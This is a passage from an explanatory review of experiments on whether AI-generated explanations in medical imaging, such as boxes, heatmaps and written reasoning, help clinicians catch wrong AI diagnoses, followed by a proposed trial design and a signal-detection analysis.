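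Marks can still help overall. In an eye-tracking experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at the areas the AI had marked and less at the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but it puts the patient at risk when the cancer is elsewhere.

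Some radiologists stay careful when software marks an image. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) describes an AI that highlighted possible tumours in children and produced many false alarms. The radiologists seemed to double-check both marked and unmarked areas, which took extra time. They may have learned to be careful because the AI made frequent mistakes. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, mammograms with at least four marks also took longer to read than those with none (34 seconds compared with 25), although the images with more marks may also have been harder to read.

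### Why the results differ

Five of the experiments compared readers who saw marks with readers who saw something else.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Source of the advice | Who saw the marks | Effect on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 cases | Staged | The same five readers, in the last session | Fewer missed cancers, no clear change in false alarms |
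| Pesapane's team (AuntMinnieEurope) | 60 of 200 cases | Real AI, altered by the researchers | The same six readers, in the last session | About half as often |
| Jabbour and colleagues (University of Michigan) | 3 of 6 cases came from a biased model | Real models, some deliberately biased | A separate, random group | No clear change |
| Senoner and colleagues | 5 of 50 cases | Real AI | A separate, random group | Slightly more often, possibly by chance |
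| 220 physicians, boxes or example images | 2 of 8 cases | Staged | A separate, random group | No clear change |

The two experiments in which marks reduced errors each had five or six readers, who always saw the marks last. The three experiments that randomly assigned people to separate groups had between 113 and 457 participants, and none found a clear benefit from the marks when the AI's advice was wrong.

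This pattern suggests that practice explains at least part of the improvement. By the last session, readers had seen each image two or three times before. They might have remembered some of the difficult ones, or noticed in earlier sessions that the AI made mistakes. A gap of a month or more makes individual images harder to remember, but it doesn't remove a general suspicion of the AI. The study would have needed to show half of the readers the marks first to separate the effect of the marks from that of practice.

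The frequency of wrong advice probably also matters. Three in ten recommendations were wrong in Pesapane's experiment, which gave careful readers more chances to become suspicious than they would have with an AI that is wrong once in ten cases. Wrong advice can also reduce the benefit of right advice. Senoner and colleagues suggest this as one reason heatmaps added only 1.5 points when Jabbour's accurate AI was right. Her participants also saw heatmaps from biased models and may have lost confidence in all of them.

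The experiment with 220 physicians compared boxes with example images rather than with AI advice alone, so it can't show whether adding boxes helps or harms. If example images also mislead people, boxes could look harmless by comparison and still lead to worse decisions than advice alone. It is equally possible that both kinds of explanation help a little.

Researchers who stage the AI's advice can control its errors, but they have to decide what a mistake looks like. In the study with 220 physicians, radiologists prepared the boxes and made wrong advice look as professional as right advice. A real model's boxes might look stranger when it is wrong, which would give readers a warning, or they might look just as neat. Studies that use real AI output avoid this problem, but the AI often makes too few mistakes in a short test to measure how people respond to them.

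Nearly all of the test sets also contained far more disease than radiologists see on a normal working day. Two thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' experiment had cancer. Radiologists who expect cancer may examine a false alarm less sceptically, but they may be slower to accept that an unmarked image is normal. In ordinary screening, where almost every image is normal, an AI that marks nothing will usually be right, and radiologists may be more tempted to trust it.

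### From single labels to grounded reports

None of these experiments used a model that writes a grounded report. Participants received a score, a category or a diagnosis, sometimes with short written findings, from an AI or from researchers simulating one. A radiologist working from a grounded report would have several sentences to check, some with boxes and some without.

Research on explanations for medical images has mostly measured outcomes other than whether clinicians reject wrong AI output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such explanations. Most used heatmaps or similar methods, and about two thirds involved ten or fewer clinicians. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it.

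Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, both using explanations designed to make people think again. One found mixed results, one found no effect, and two found harm. Of the two studies that used heatmap-type explanations, one found no effect, and in the other, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Explanations thus increase trust much more reliably than they help people catch mistakes, and a developer who measures only trust could easily conclude that they do both.

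Even accurate AI advice may change little in a busy hospital. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations with clinicians in real time during patient care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps from an accurate AI and didn't change their diagnoses. Clinicians who ignore AI advice aren't misled when it is wrong, but they also don't benefit when it is right.

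Draft reports are harder to ignore because the radiologist starts from the AI's text and has to delete or rewrite whatever is wrong. They also often omit findings. Missing marks did the most damage in Taib and colleagues' experiment, so testing grounded reports for omissions is most urgent.

The wording of a finding may matter as much as the box. A radiologist who writes "possible small nodule" cautions the reader, and a score of 10 out of 100 has a similar effect. MAIRA-2 learned to write its grounded findings without such wording. Readers may therefore find a plain "nodule in the right upper lobe" with a box harder to dismiss, responding to it more as they would to the word "Abnormal" read aloud than to a low score.

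## Does written reasoning help clinicians find errors?

A box around a pale patch at the base of a lung doesn't show whether the patch is pneumonia or a collapse. If the model also writes down its reasons, such as a lowered fissure for a collapse, a clinician can check them against the image. If the fissure is in its normal place, the clinician has grounds to doubt the diagnosis. But a clinician who was unsure about the patch may also accept "collapse" because the argument for it sounds competent.

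### A second look at ARIVE's reports

The most direct test used ARIVE, the model that requests crops of the X-ray while it writes out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues had one experienced radiologist check 100 of its reports against the X-rays and note which contained a clinically significant error, meaning a false or missing finding. Two weeks later, the radiologist rechecked the reports, this time with ARIVE's reasoning and the regions it had requested.

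The radiologist flagged 8 reports in the first session and 11 in the second, including all 8 from the first. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. Over 100 reports, the extra time comes to roughly half an hour, for three more flagged reports.

The reasoning may not be why the radiologist found the three errors. Anyone who reads the same X-ray twice may notice more the second time, and the session with reasoning always came second. The sessions were two weeks apart, which is long enough to forget most images but perhaps not the difficult ones. The radiologist also spent 18 seconds longer on each report in the second session, and might have found the same errors by spending that time on the X-ray alone. Huang and colleagues had no session in which the radiologist reread the reports without the reasoning, so they can't separate these effects from the effect of the reasoning.

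The numbers are also very small. If a second reading were equally likely to add a flag or remove one, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four. Another radiologist might have gained nothing from the reasoning, or found it convincing and withdrawn some flags.

Nobody independently established how many of the 100 reports were wrong. The three new flags could be real errors or false alarms prompted by the reasoning, and the radiologist may have missed other errors both times. When the radiologist graded a different set of 100 ARIVE reports, without knowing which system had written them, only half needed at most minor edits. That is a stricter standard than having no clinically significant errors, but it shows how much the count depends on what the reviewer is asked.

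The radiologist also graded ARIVE's reasoning for the 100 reports in the two-session review, and gave it a 4 or 5 out of 5 for factual correctness in 99 cases. At least 10 of the 11 flagged reports therefore came with reasoning that the radiologist considered largely correct. This makes sense if many of the errors were omissions, because reasoning can leave out a finding and still be accurate in everything it mentions.

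Written reasoning can expose one kind of omission that boxes can't. ARIVE's reasoning sometimes includes a finding, such as pneumonia, that is missing from its report, and a reader who compares the two can add it back to the report. Huang and colleagues don't say whether any of the three additional errors were omissions of this kind.

The radiologist also probably didn't read all of the reasoning. ARIVE learned from examples that average 400 words, which take well over a minute to read at an ordinary pace. If its own reasoning is about as long, a reader who spent 42.5 seconds on the X-ray, the report and the reasoning together must have skimmed.

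Huang and colleagues themselves warn that a fluent rationale could make a wrong finding more credible. In the case where ARIVE wrongly reported a mildly enlarged heart, the written reasoning lets a reader trace the claim to the step where it first appeared. But the reader also sees the claim twice, the first time beside a picture of the heart.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

A much larger experiment tested written reasoning without marked regions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, which gave 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The advice came from GPT-4, a multimodal language model that is now several generations old. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist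 to one of four groups:

- no advice;
- a short answer, with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, with a brief justification for each;
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists GPT-4's advice as a step-by-step explanation, a short answer, or a list of diagnoses, and gave another group no advice. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no advice, 7.2 points more often than the short-answer group, and 9.7 points more often than the list group. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice so they could count how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. For the list, following the advice meant choosing the first diagnosis.

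| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis: explanation right / wrong | Followed a wrong diagnosis: explanation right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the model's advice is sound. Their comparison with the list supports this, but the one with the short answer doesn't. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the short answer.

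So the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer must have come mostly from something other than radiologists finding errors. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave a short answer. One more right answer would raise the radiologists' accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on how many of them would have solved that case despite wrong advice. Much of the rest probably came from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often, as they also did with boxes and heatmaps.

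Radiologists in the step-by-step group followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). This suggests they weren't checking the reasoning, since faulty reasoning should have made some of them less likely to follow the diagnosis. The two figures come from different cases, so the gap itself means little, but Spitzer and colleagues also observe that the correctness of the explanation had limited influence.

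The advantage over the short answer is also statistically fragile. Its uncertainty range runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background. It remained significant after they adjusted for how often GPT-4's advice was right. When they analyzed only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step explanations. But radiologists without advice solved 78% of those cases, so the cases were fairly easy and provide little evidence about how people handle errors.

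GPT-4's ranked list of five diagnoses did worse than one might expect, given that doctors routinely list alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Fok and Weld's proposal to draw the route to each of the maze's three exits follows much the same idea. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of the seven the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists still chose the wrong first option most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. That can't explain why they passed over a right answer listed second. Perhaps the ranking influenced them more than the reasons did.

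GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have scored higher by accepting everything it wrote. Its reasoning also drew heavily on the written case descriptions. In the published example, the description mentions a mass in the eye socket and multiple masses in the liver, and the explanation uses those facts to support a diagnosis of cancer that has spread from the eye. A radiologist can compare such an argument with the description in a few seconds. Reasoning about a faint patch on a chest X-ray is harder to check because its premises are interpretations of the image.

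### Accurate reasons for a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion. For example, an AI might suggest bleeding into the lungs and point to hazy patches in both lungs. The patches are real, but fluid from heart failure is causing them.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested how such explanations affect people's judgments of chest X-rays. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, aiming for people who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both, in random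 order.

Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the suggestion was right. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

| | AI suggestion wrong | AI suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Worse explanation | Reveals the mistake | Confuses the reader |
| Better explanation | Misleads the reader | Convinces the reader, correctly |

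Across all the X-rays, no type of explanation was clearly better than another. When the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were right less often than those with a heatmap (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3). Better explanations did the most harm in these cases. Participants who read one were about 10% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than participants who had no explanation.

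Written explanations had the opposite effect when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants then did 6.6 points better with text than with a heatmap, because poor text mostly didn't deter them from accepting the AI's correct answer the way a poor heatmap did. They seem to have accepted the text largely regardless of its quality. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation and 63.8% of the time in the other conditions.

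The participants liked the heatmaps least and the text best, even though the text misled them most. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

### Lay users, family doctors and students

Expertise should help people resist a good argument for a wrong diagnosis, because doing so takes knowledge of the alternatives. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. A classifier diagnosed each image and was correct on 10 of the 12 that each person saw. Some participants saw only the classifier's diagnosis, and others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a language model's explanation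 for the diagnosis.

| What lay users saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped clinicians most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points in the first case and lowered it by 6.5 in the second, so they improved overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. When the AI was right 83% of the time, they were the best option on average.

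The explanations rarely contained invented signs. In one example, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model correctly described the mole as asymmetric. Asymmetry is a textbook warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too. Kayser and colleagues' experiment included the same misleading combination of a mostly accurate description and a wrong diagnosis.

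A separate group of 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 21 percentage points more often with it. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Lead author Orson Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that this may be because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

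That may be right, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. People who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If the AI's explanation persuaded a doctor to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, that doctor would count as unaffected.

Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. Here too, though, someone who rarely recognises skin diseases will probably miss the two or three cases with wrong advice and count as deferential, whether or not the AI influenced them.

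The timing of the AI's advice also complicates Xu's explanation. Half of the participants saw the advice before giving their own diagnosis. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is a difference of only about four people, but it fits the idea that physicians resist a bad argument mainly when they have already formed their own view.

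Written explanations didn't make the physicians more accurate overall than the prediction alone did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone, though the difference could be chance. The explanations did help physicians judge how sure to be, as the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. That could matter because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a specialist.

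### Reasons and regions together

A grounded report with reasoning would combine text with a marked region, and the closest evidence on this combination is encouraging. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, adding a heatmap to a written explanation removed most of its tendency to persuade participants to accept wrong suggestions. When explanations were good for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones, participants with both text and heatmap did better than those with no explanation (by 6.3 points), text alone (7.1) or a heatmap alone (4.5). When explanations were poor for right suggestions and good for wrong ones, participants with both did about 4 points worse than those with no explanation, although this difference could be chance.

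The heatmap may have helped because it was partly independent of the text. It came from the classifier that suggested the finding, while the text generator received that finding and wrote an explanation to fit it. The heatmap could therefore look odd even when the text read well. MAIRA-2's boxes are less independent because the model produces them after the sentence. ARIVE picks its region before interpreting it, but the region is usually a whole lung or the heart, and a box around a whole lung seldom looks odd.

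Specialists can also benefit from explanations that combine text with marked regions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its diagnoses this way, and reports that the explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7% when the AI explained its advice and 79.9% when it did not. The explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists, worsened those of 20 and made no difference to 22.

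A survey is the nearest thing to a test of grounded reports with several clinicians. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to compare eight ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray. A box together with a written report came first for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. On a five-point scale, it scored 4.18 for understandability, compared with 3.70 for the report alone and 3.67 for the box alone.

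Participants also used each method to diagnose two X-rays, one where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. With the box and report, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The test can't show whether the box and report exposed errors better than the other methods, because each method had only one wrong case and some X-rays may have been harder than others. It does show that people can rate an explanation highly and still make many mistakes with it.

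The explanations were also mock-ups, and some included evidence that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. In one illustration, the AI diagnoses a collapsed part of the lung, but the report offered as its explanation describes air around the lung and does not mention a collapse. A real model would usually write a report that agreed with its diagnosis, making the mistake harder to spot.

Developers' own surveys are more favourable. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reported that full written reasoning increased their confidence, helped them look for errors and shortened reporting. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists' average reported time per CT scan fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with AI. They also rated whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions, which is hard to judge about oneself. The paper describes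 the findings as preliminary perceptions and leaves accuracy and safety for separate evaluation.

The shorter reporting times in the CT survey are compatible with the longer review times in ARIVE because the tasks were different. Readers in the CT survey could copy and edit a finished report instead of writing their own. ARIVE's radiologist had a finished report in both sessions, so the reasoning was additional text to read.

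### Text that sounds like a careful reading

This reasoning is persuasive partly because of how developers produce it. Myronenko and colleagues recorded radiologists thinking aloud as they read 100 X-rays, then had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in the same style. One original report describes a tube, air and fluid around the right lung, and an enlarged heart. The rewritten version covers the whole chest in order and adds that the windpipe is clear and that the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs look normal, though the original doesn't mention the windpipe or the bones.

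Those statements may be true, but the rewriting model had only the report, not the image, to check them against. A model trained on such text learns to write as if it had inspected every structure, whether or not it has. ARIVE's developers used this team's reasoning examples as templates for their own, but told the rewriting model to keep to the report's findings.

Written reasoning can make omissions harder for clinicians to find. A paragraph that calls the ribs normal suggests that they were checked, so the reader may skip them and miss a fracture. An ordinary draft that doesn't mention the ribs leaves open whether anyone checked them.

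### Why the experiments disagree

Kayser and colleagues found that text explanations made participants more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and Xu and colleagues found the same among lay users. Spitzer and colleagues found no such effect when they compared long explanations with short answers. Part of the difference comes from what each study used as a comparison. Spitzer's short answers averaged 63 words of fluent prose and often included a brief reason, so both groups were reading an argument. Kayser's and Xu's participants without text saw only a label, sometimes with an image. Step-by-step reasoning may be no more persuasive than a short paragraph, while both are more persuasive than a label.

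The readers also differed in expertise. Spitzer's radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, while Kayser's participants included students and Xu's lay users had no training. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much. Experience doesn't protect people completely, since Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong advice from the list more often than not, whether its explanation was right or wrong.

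Whether a written reason cites findings that distinguish between diagnoses probably matters as much as how well it reads. For example, a lowered fissure favours a collapse over pneumonia, but an opacity at the base fits both, so confirming the opacity makes the reader more confident without showing which diagnosis is right. None of these experiments sorted explanations by whether they cited distinguishing findings. Kayser and colleagues came closest, but they rated whether the information was correct, not whether it would have been different under another diagnosis.

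The reader's task may also matter. ARIVE's radiologist was looking for errors in a finished report, which is a reason to read sceptically. Most of the other participants were making a diagnosis with the AI's answer in view. A radiologist who drafts reports with AI has to diagnose and check for errors at the same time, usually in a hurry.

Advice with supporting evidence can improve decisions overall while still causing some errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* found that 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used an assistant that cites its sources, and that helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones nearly five to one. The study compared using the assistant with working unaided, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

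## What it would take to validate such explanations

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which clinicians checked a real model's grounded reports, including ones with errors, both with and without the marked regions. Researchers could run one now with old scans. It would test only whether clinicians judge better when they see the region, so the other three claims need their own tests. Before each test, researchers should decide which result would count against the claim.

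| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region is in the right place | How often the box's centre lies on the finding, and how often the box misses it completely | A second radiologist's boxes, and a fixed box at the average position for that finding | The model does no better than the fixed box |
| The sentence depends on the region | How often the sentence disappears after researchers replace what is inside the model's own box | The same edit to an equal area elsewhere | The sentence disappears equally often after both edits |
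| Clinicians judge better when they see the region | Share of false sentences they reject and share of true ones they accept | The same drafts without regions | They reject fewer false sentences, or do just as well with irrelevant regions |
| Clinicians are right to trust the system | Serious errors and omissions in signed reports, for a stated task | A limit set in advance, and the same hospital's reports without AI | Errors exceed the limit, or clinicians accept a worse version just as readily |

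A fixed box is a weak but useful baseline. For each kind of finding, software averages the positions of the boxes in the training images and places the resulting box on every new scan. This may do well for organs but should score badly for nodules, and a model that can't outperform it hasn't located anything in the individual patient. Boxes attached to false sentences should count as failures.

To test whether a model's output depends on the areas it marks, researchers should edit those areas. Erasure experiments so far have instead used areas that experts outlined. Researchers should also test the model's false sentences this way. If the model stops reporting a false nodule after software smooths out the rib crossing inside the marked box, the developer knows which kind of image to add to the training data.

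Trust is the hardest part to test. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) defines warranted trust as trust caused by the AI's trustworthiness. Researchers could check for it by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether clinicians respond. For example, they could give clinicians a version of the model that reports more nodules that aren't there but draws equally neat boxes. If clinicians accept its sentences as often as the original's, their trust must depend on something other than the quality of the output.

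The system also needs a stated task. Starke and colleagues discuss software that writes the whole report for chest X-rays it classifies as normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, its sensitivity was 99.8% and its specificity 36.4%. It would pass about 2 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays as normal, and report just over a third of the normal ones without a radiologist. A hospital can decide whether 2 in 1,000 is acceptable and check the figure on its own patients without using any boxes. A model that drafts full reports needs a limit like this for each important finding.

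### The missing trial

In the trial, clinicians would check draft reports from one grounded model and correct whatever they thought was wrong. Each draft would appear in one of four forms:

- **Draft alone:** the text without any regions.
- **Model's regions:** the same text with the regions the model drew.
- **Irrelevant regions:** the same text with regions of the same number and size, moved to plausible places that don't contain the evidence.
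- **Regions and reasons:** the same text with the model's regions and its written reasons.

The report text has to be identical in all four forms, or a difference in wording could explain the results. This makes it harder to choose a model, because MAIRA-2 draws boxes around abnormalities but leaves out most interpretation, while ARIVE writes reasons but mostly marks whole organs. Researchers would need a model that both marks abnormalities and gives reasons, or would have to use a second model to add reasons to MAIRA-2's sentences and accept that these were written after MAIRA-2 produced its report.

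The drafts should contain the model's own errors, because those come with the boxes it draws when it is wrong. But if 12.3% of reports have an error within a sentence, as with MAIRA-X, a clinician would have to read about 585 reports to find 72 such cases. To get enough errors, researchers can select more of the faulty drafts from a large pool and plant further errors.

Planted errors need believable boxes. If researchers change "left" to "right" in a sentence but keep the old box, the mismatch reveals the error. MAIRA-2 could help because it can add boxes to sentences written by someone else. Researchers could insert "nodule in the left lower lobe" into a draft and have the model box the best-fitting spot, as it does for its own sentences. They should still report results for natural and planted errors separately, in case clinicians find one kind easier to spot.

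Some drafts should also omit a finding, since omissions were the larger problem in MAIRA-X's reports. Researchers can delete a true sentence together with its box and count how often clinicians add the finding back.

To establish which sentences are false, a separate panel of radiologists would read the scans without AI. For chest X-rays, the researchers could choose patients who also had a CT scan within a day or so, which would settle many disputes about nodules and small amounts of fluid.

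If clinicians reject 40% of false sentences with the draft alone and 30% with regions, the trial needs about 350 decisions on false sentences for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty clinicians could provide them by reading 144 reports each, half of them with one false sentence. Each clinician would then see 18 false sentences in each form, for a total of 360 decisions per form. At three minutes a report, this would take each clinician about seven hours, spread over several sessions. Decisions by the same clinician or about the same sentence tend to be similar, so the trial would need more than 20 clinicians.

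Clinicians would become suspicious if half of all reports contained errors. With 60 clinicians, only 24 of the 144 reports each one reads would need a false sentence. That is one report in six, which is much closer to MAIRA-X's natural error rate. The trial would cost three times as much, but its results would apply better to ordinary work. The group should include trainees and emergency doctors as well as experienced radiologists, with enough of each to compare them.

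Each clinician should see each scan only once. The researchers would divide the 144 reports into four sets and rotate the sets through the four forms, so that one clinician sees a given report as text alone and another sees it with the model's regions. They would also randomize the order of the forms for each clinician, so that practice could not explain the result, as it could in the experiments where readers always saw the marks last.

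### What the irrelevant regions isolate

Comparing results with the draft alone to results with the model's regions added shows the total effect of adding boxes, but not its cause. The boxes may direct the clinician to the evidence, or they may just prompt a second look at the image or make the sentence look better supported. Boxes on irrelevant regions differ from the model's boxes only in location, so any difference in results between the two must come from where the boxes are.

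The likely pattern depends on what clinicians do with a box. The table shows the expected change from the draft alone.

| What clinicians do with a box | True sentence, model's region | True sentence, irrelevant region | False sentence, irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | No change | No change | No change |
| Take any box as support | Accept more often | Accept more often | Accept more often |
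| Look inside it | Accept more often | Accept less often | Accept less often |

The middle row would be the most damaging result for the makers' case. If clinicians accepted more sentences whether or not the box contained anything, the boxes would be making the sentences more convincing without helping clinicians judge them. A trial with only the first two forms could easily miss this, because the results for true sentences shown with the model's regions are the same in the middle and bottom rows.

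It is harder to predict how clinicians will judge false sentences shown with the model's own box. The model tends to place its box on whatever most resembles the finding, such as the rib crossing, while an irrelevant box in the same lobe encloses ordinary lung. If clinicians reject more false sentences with the irrelevant box than with the model's, then the model's tendency to mark lookalikes is making its mistakes harder to catch.

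The irrelevant regions have to be plausible. For a nodule in the right upper lobe, the box should go elsewhere in that lobe, since a box over the stomach would only test whether clinicians are paying attention. The panel should confirm that the new spot is normal. When disease fills both lungs, no such spot exists, so the comparison has to leave out sentences that describe it.

Empty boxes could also bias the rest of the trial, because a clinician who has seen ten of them may start ignoring all boxes, including the good ones. To address this, the researchers can present the four forms as different products and separately analyze the first set of reports each clinician read, before they saw the other forms. With 60 clinicians, 15 would start with each form. If each clinician judged six false sentences in that first set, there would be only 90 decisions per form, enough to detect a large effect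 but not a small one.

### Why overall accuracy can hide missed errors

Suppose clinicians check 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are false, and the trial gives these invented results:

| | Without regions | With regions |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences rejected, out of 100 | 40 | 30 |
| True sentences rejected, out of 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Sentences judged correctly, out of 1,000 | 895 | 921 |
| False sentences left in the reports | 60 | 70 |

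Without marked regions, the clinicians correctly reject 40 false sentences and keep 855 true ones. With regions, they correctly reject 30 false sentences and keep 891 true ones. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 92.1%, which a developer could truthfully advertise, even though 10 more false sentences reach the doctors who ordered the scans.

Accuracy rises because most of the sentences are true. A clinician who signed every draft unread would judge 900 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, more than the careful clinicians did without marked regions.

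In this example, though, the regions do carry information. When clinicians reject a sentence without regions, they are right 40 times out of 85, or 47% of the time. With regions they are right 30 times out of 39, or 77%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer, puts this into a single number:

d′ = z(share of false sentences rejected) − z(share of true sentences rejected)

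Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. A higher d′ means clinicians distinguish true from false sentences better. d′ rises from 1.39 without marked regions to 1.80 with them.

The regions have therefore made the clinicians better at telling true sentences from false ones, but also more reluctant to reject any sentence. If the clinicians had still rejected 5% of true sentences, as they did before, a d′ of 1.80 implies that they would have caught about 56 of the 100 false sentences, not 30. A hospital with this result might keep the regions and train its staff to challenge more sentences.

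If the regions had carried no information and only made clinicians more reluctant to accept sentences, d′ would have stayed at 1.39. The clinicians would have caught about 17 false sentences and judged about 908 sentences correctly, more than the 895 without regions. Accuracy improves in both cases, so the trial has to report the rejection rates for true and false sentences separately. The d′ calculation assumes that the clinicians' doubts about true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true at best.

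In the example, the marked regions keep clinicians from deleting 36 true sentences but lead them to accept 10 more false ones. The regions do more harm than good if accepting a false sentence is more than 3.6 times as bad as deleting a true one. A false report of cancer may lead to a biopsy, while deleting a true remark about an old rib fracture may not matter, so the trial should also weight mistakes by their likely consequences.

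### Why trust ratings are the wrong outcome

Asking clinicians how much they trust a system is far easier than counting errors. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found 10 studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five studies found that explanations increased trust, and two found that they could raise or lower it, depending on the kind of explanation. The other three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

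Even the evidence about trust is weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all 10 studies, which had between 2 and 295 physicians each. The studies also measured trust differently. One measured whether physicians intended to use the AI. Another treated radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a sign of trust, and found that this confidence was not associated with accuracy.

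The larger problem is that a rise in trust could be good or bad. None of the 10 studies examined how much trust would be appropriate, and few reported how well the AI performed. If an AI is wrong half the time, an explanation that raises trust from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale probably does harm.

Two of the studies show that explanations can increase trust without improving judgement, or improve judgement with little effect on trust. In one, 41 practitioners making decisions about chemotherapy were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. In the other, Gaube and colleagues' arrows helped physicians outside radiology but had little effect on how much they trusted the advice. If trust had been the only measure, the explanations in the first study would have looked better than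 the arrows, and the benefit of the arrows would have been missed.

In one interview study in the review, some of the 24 physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations because they seemed redundant or slowed them down, and some used them only to confirm what they already thought. The trial could therefore record whether clinicians look at the marked regions, either by eye tracking or by requiring a click to display each one. This would help show whether poor results come from regions that mislead clinicians or from regions they ignore. Requiring a click would change clinicians' behaviour, so eye tracking is better if the researchers can afford it.

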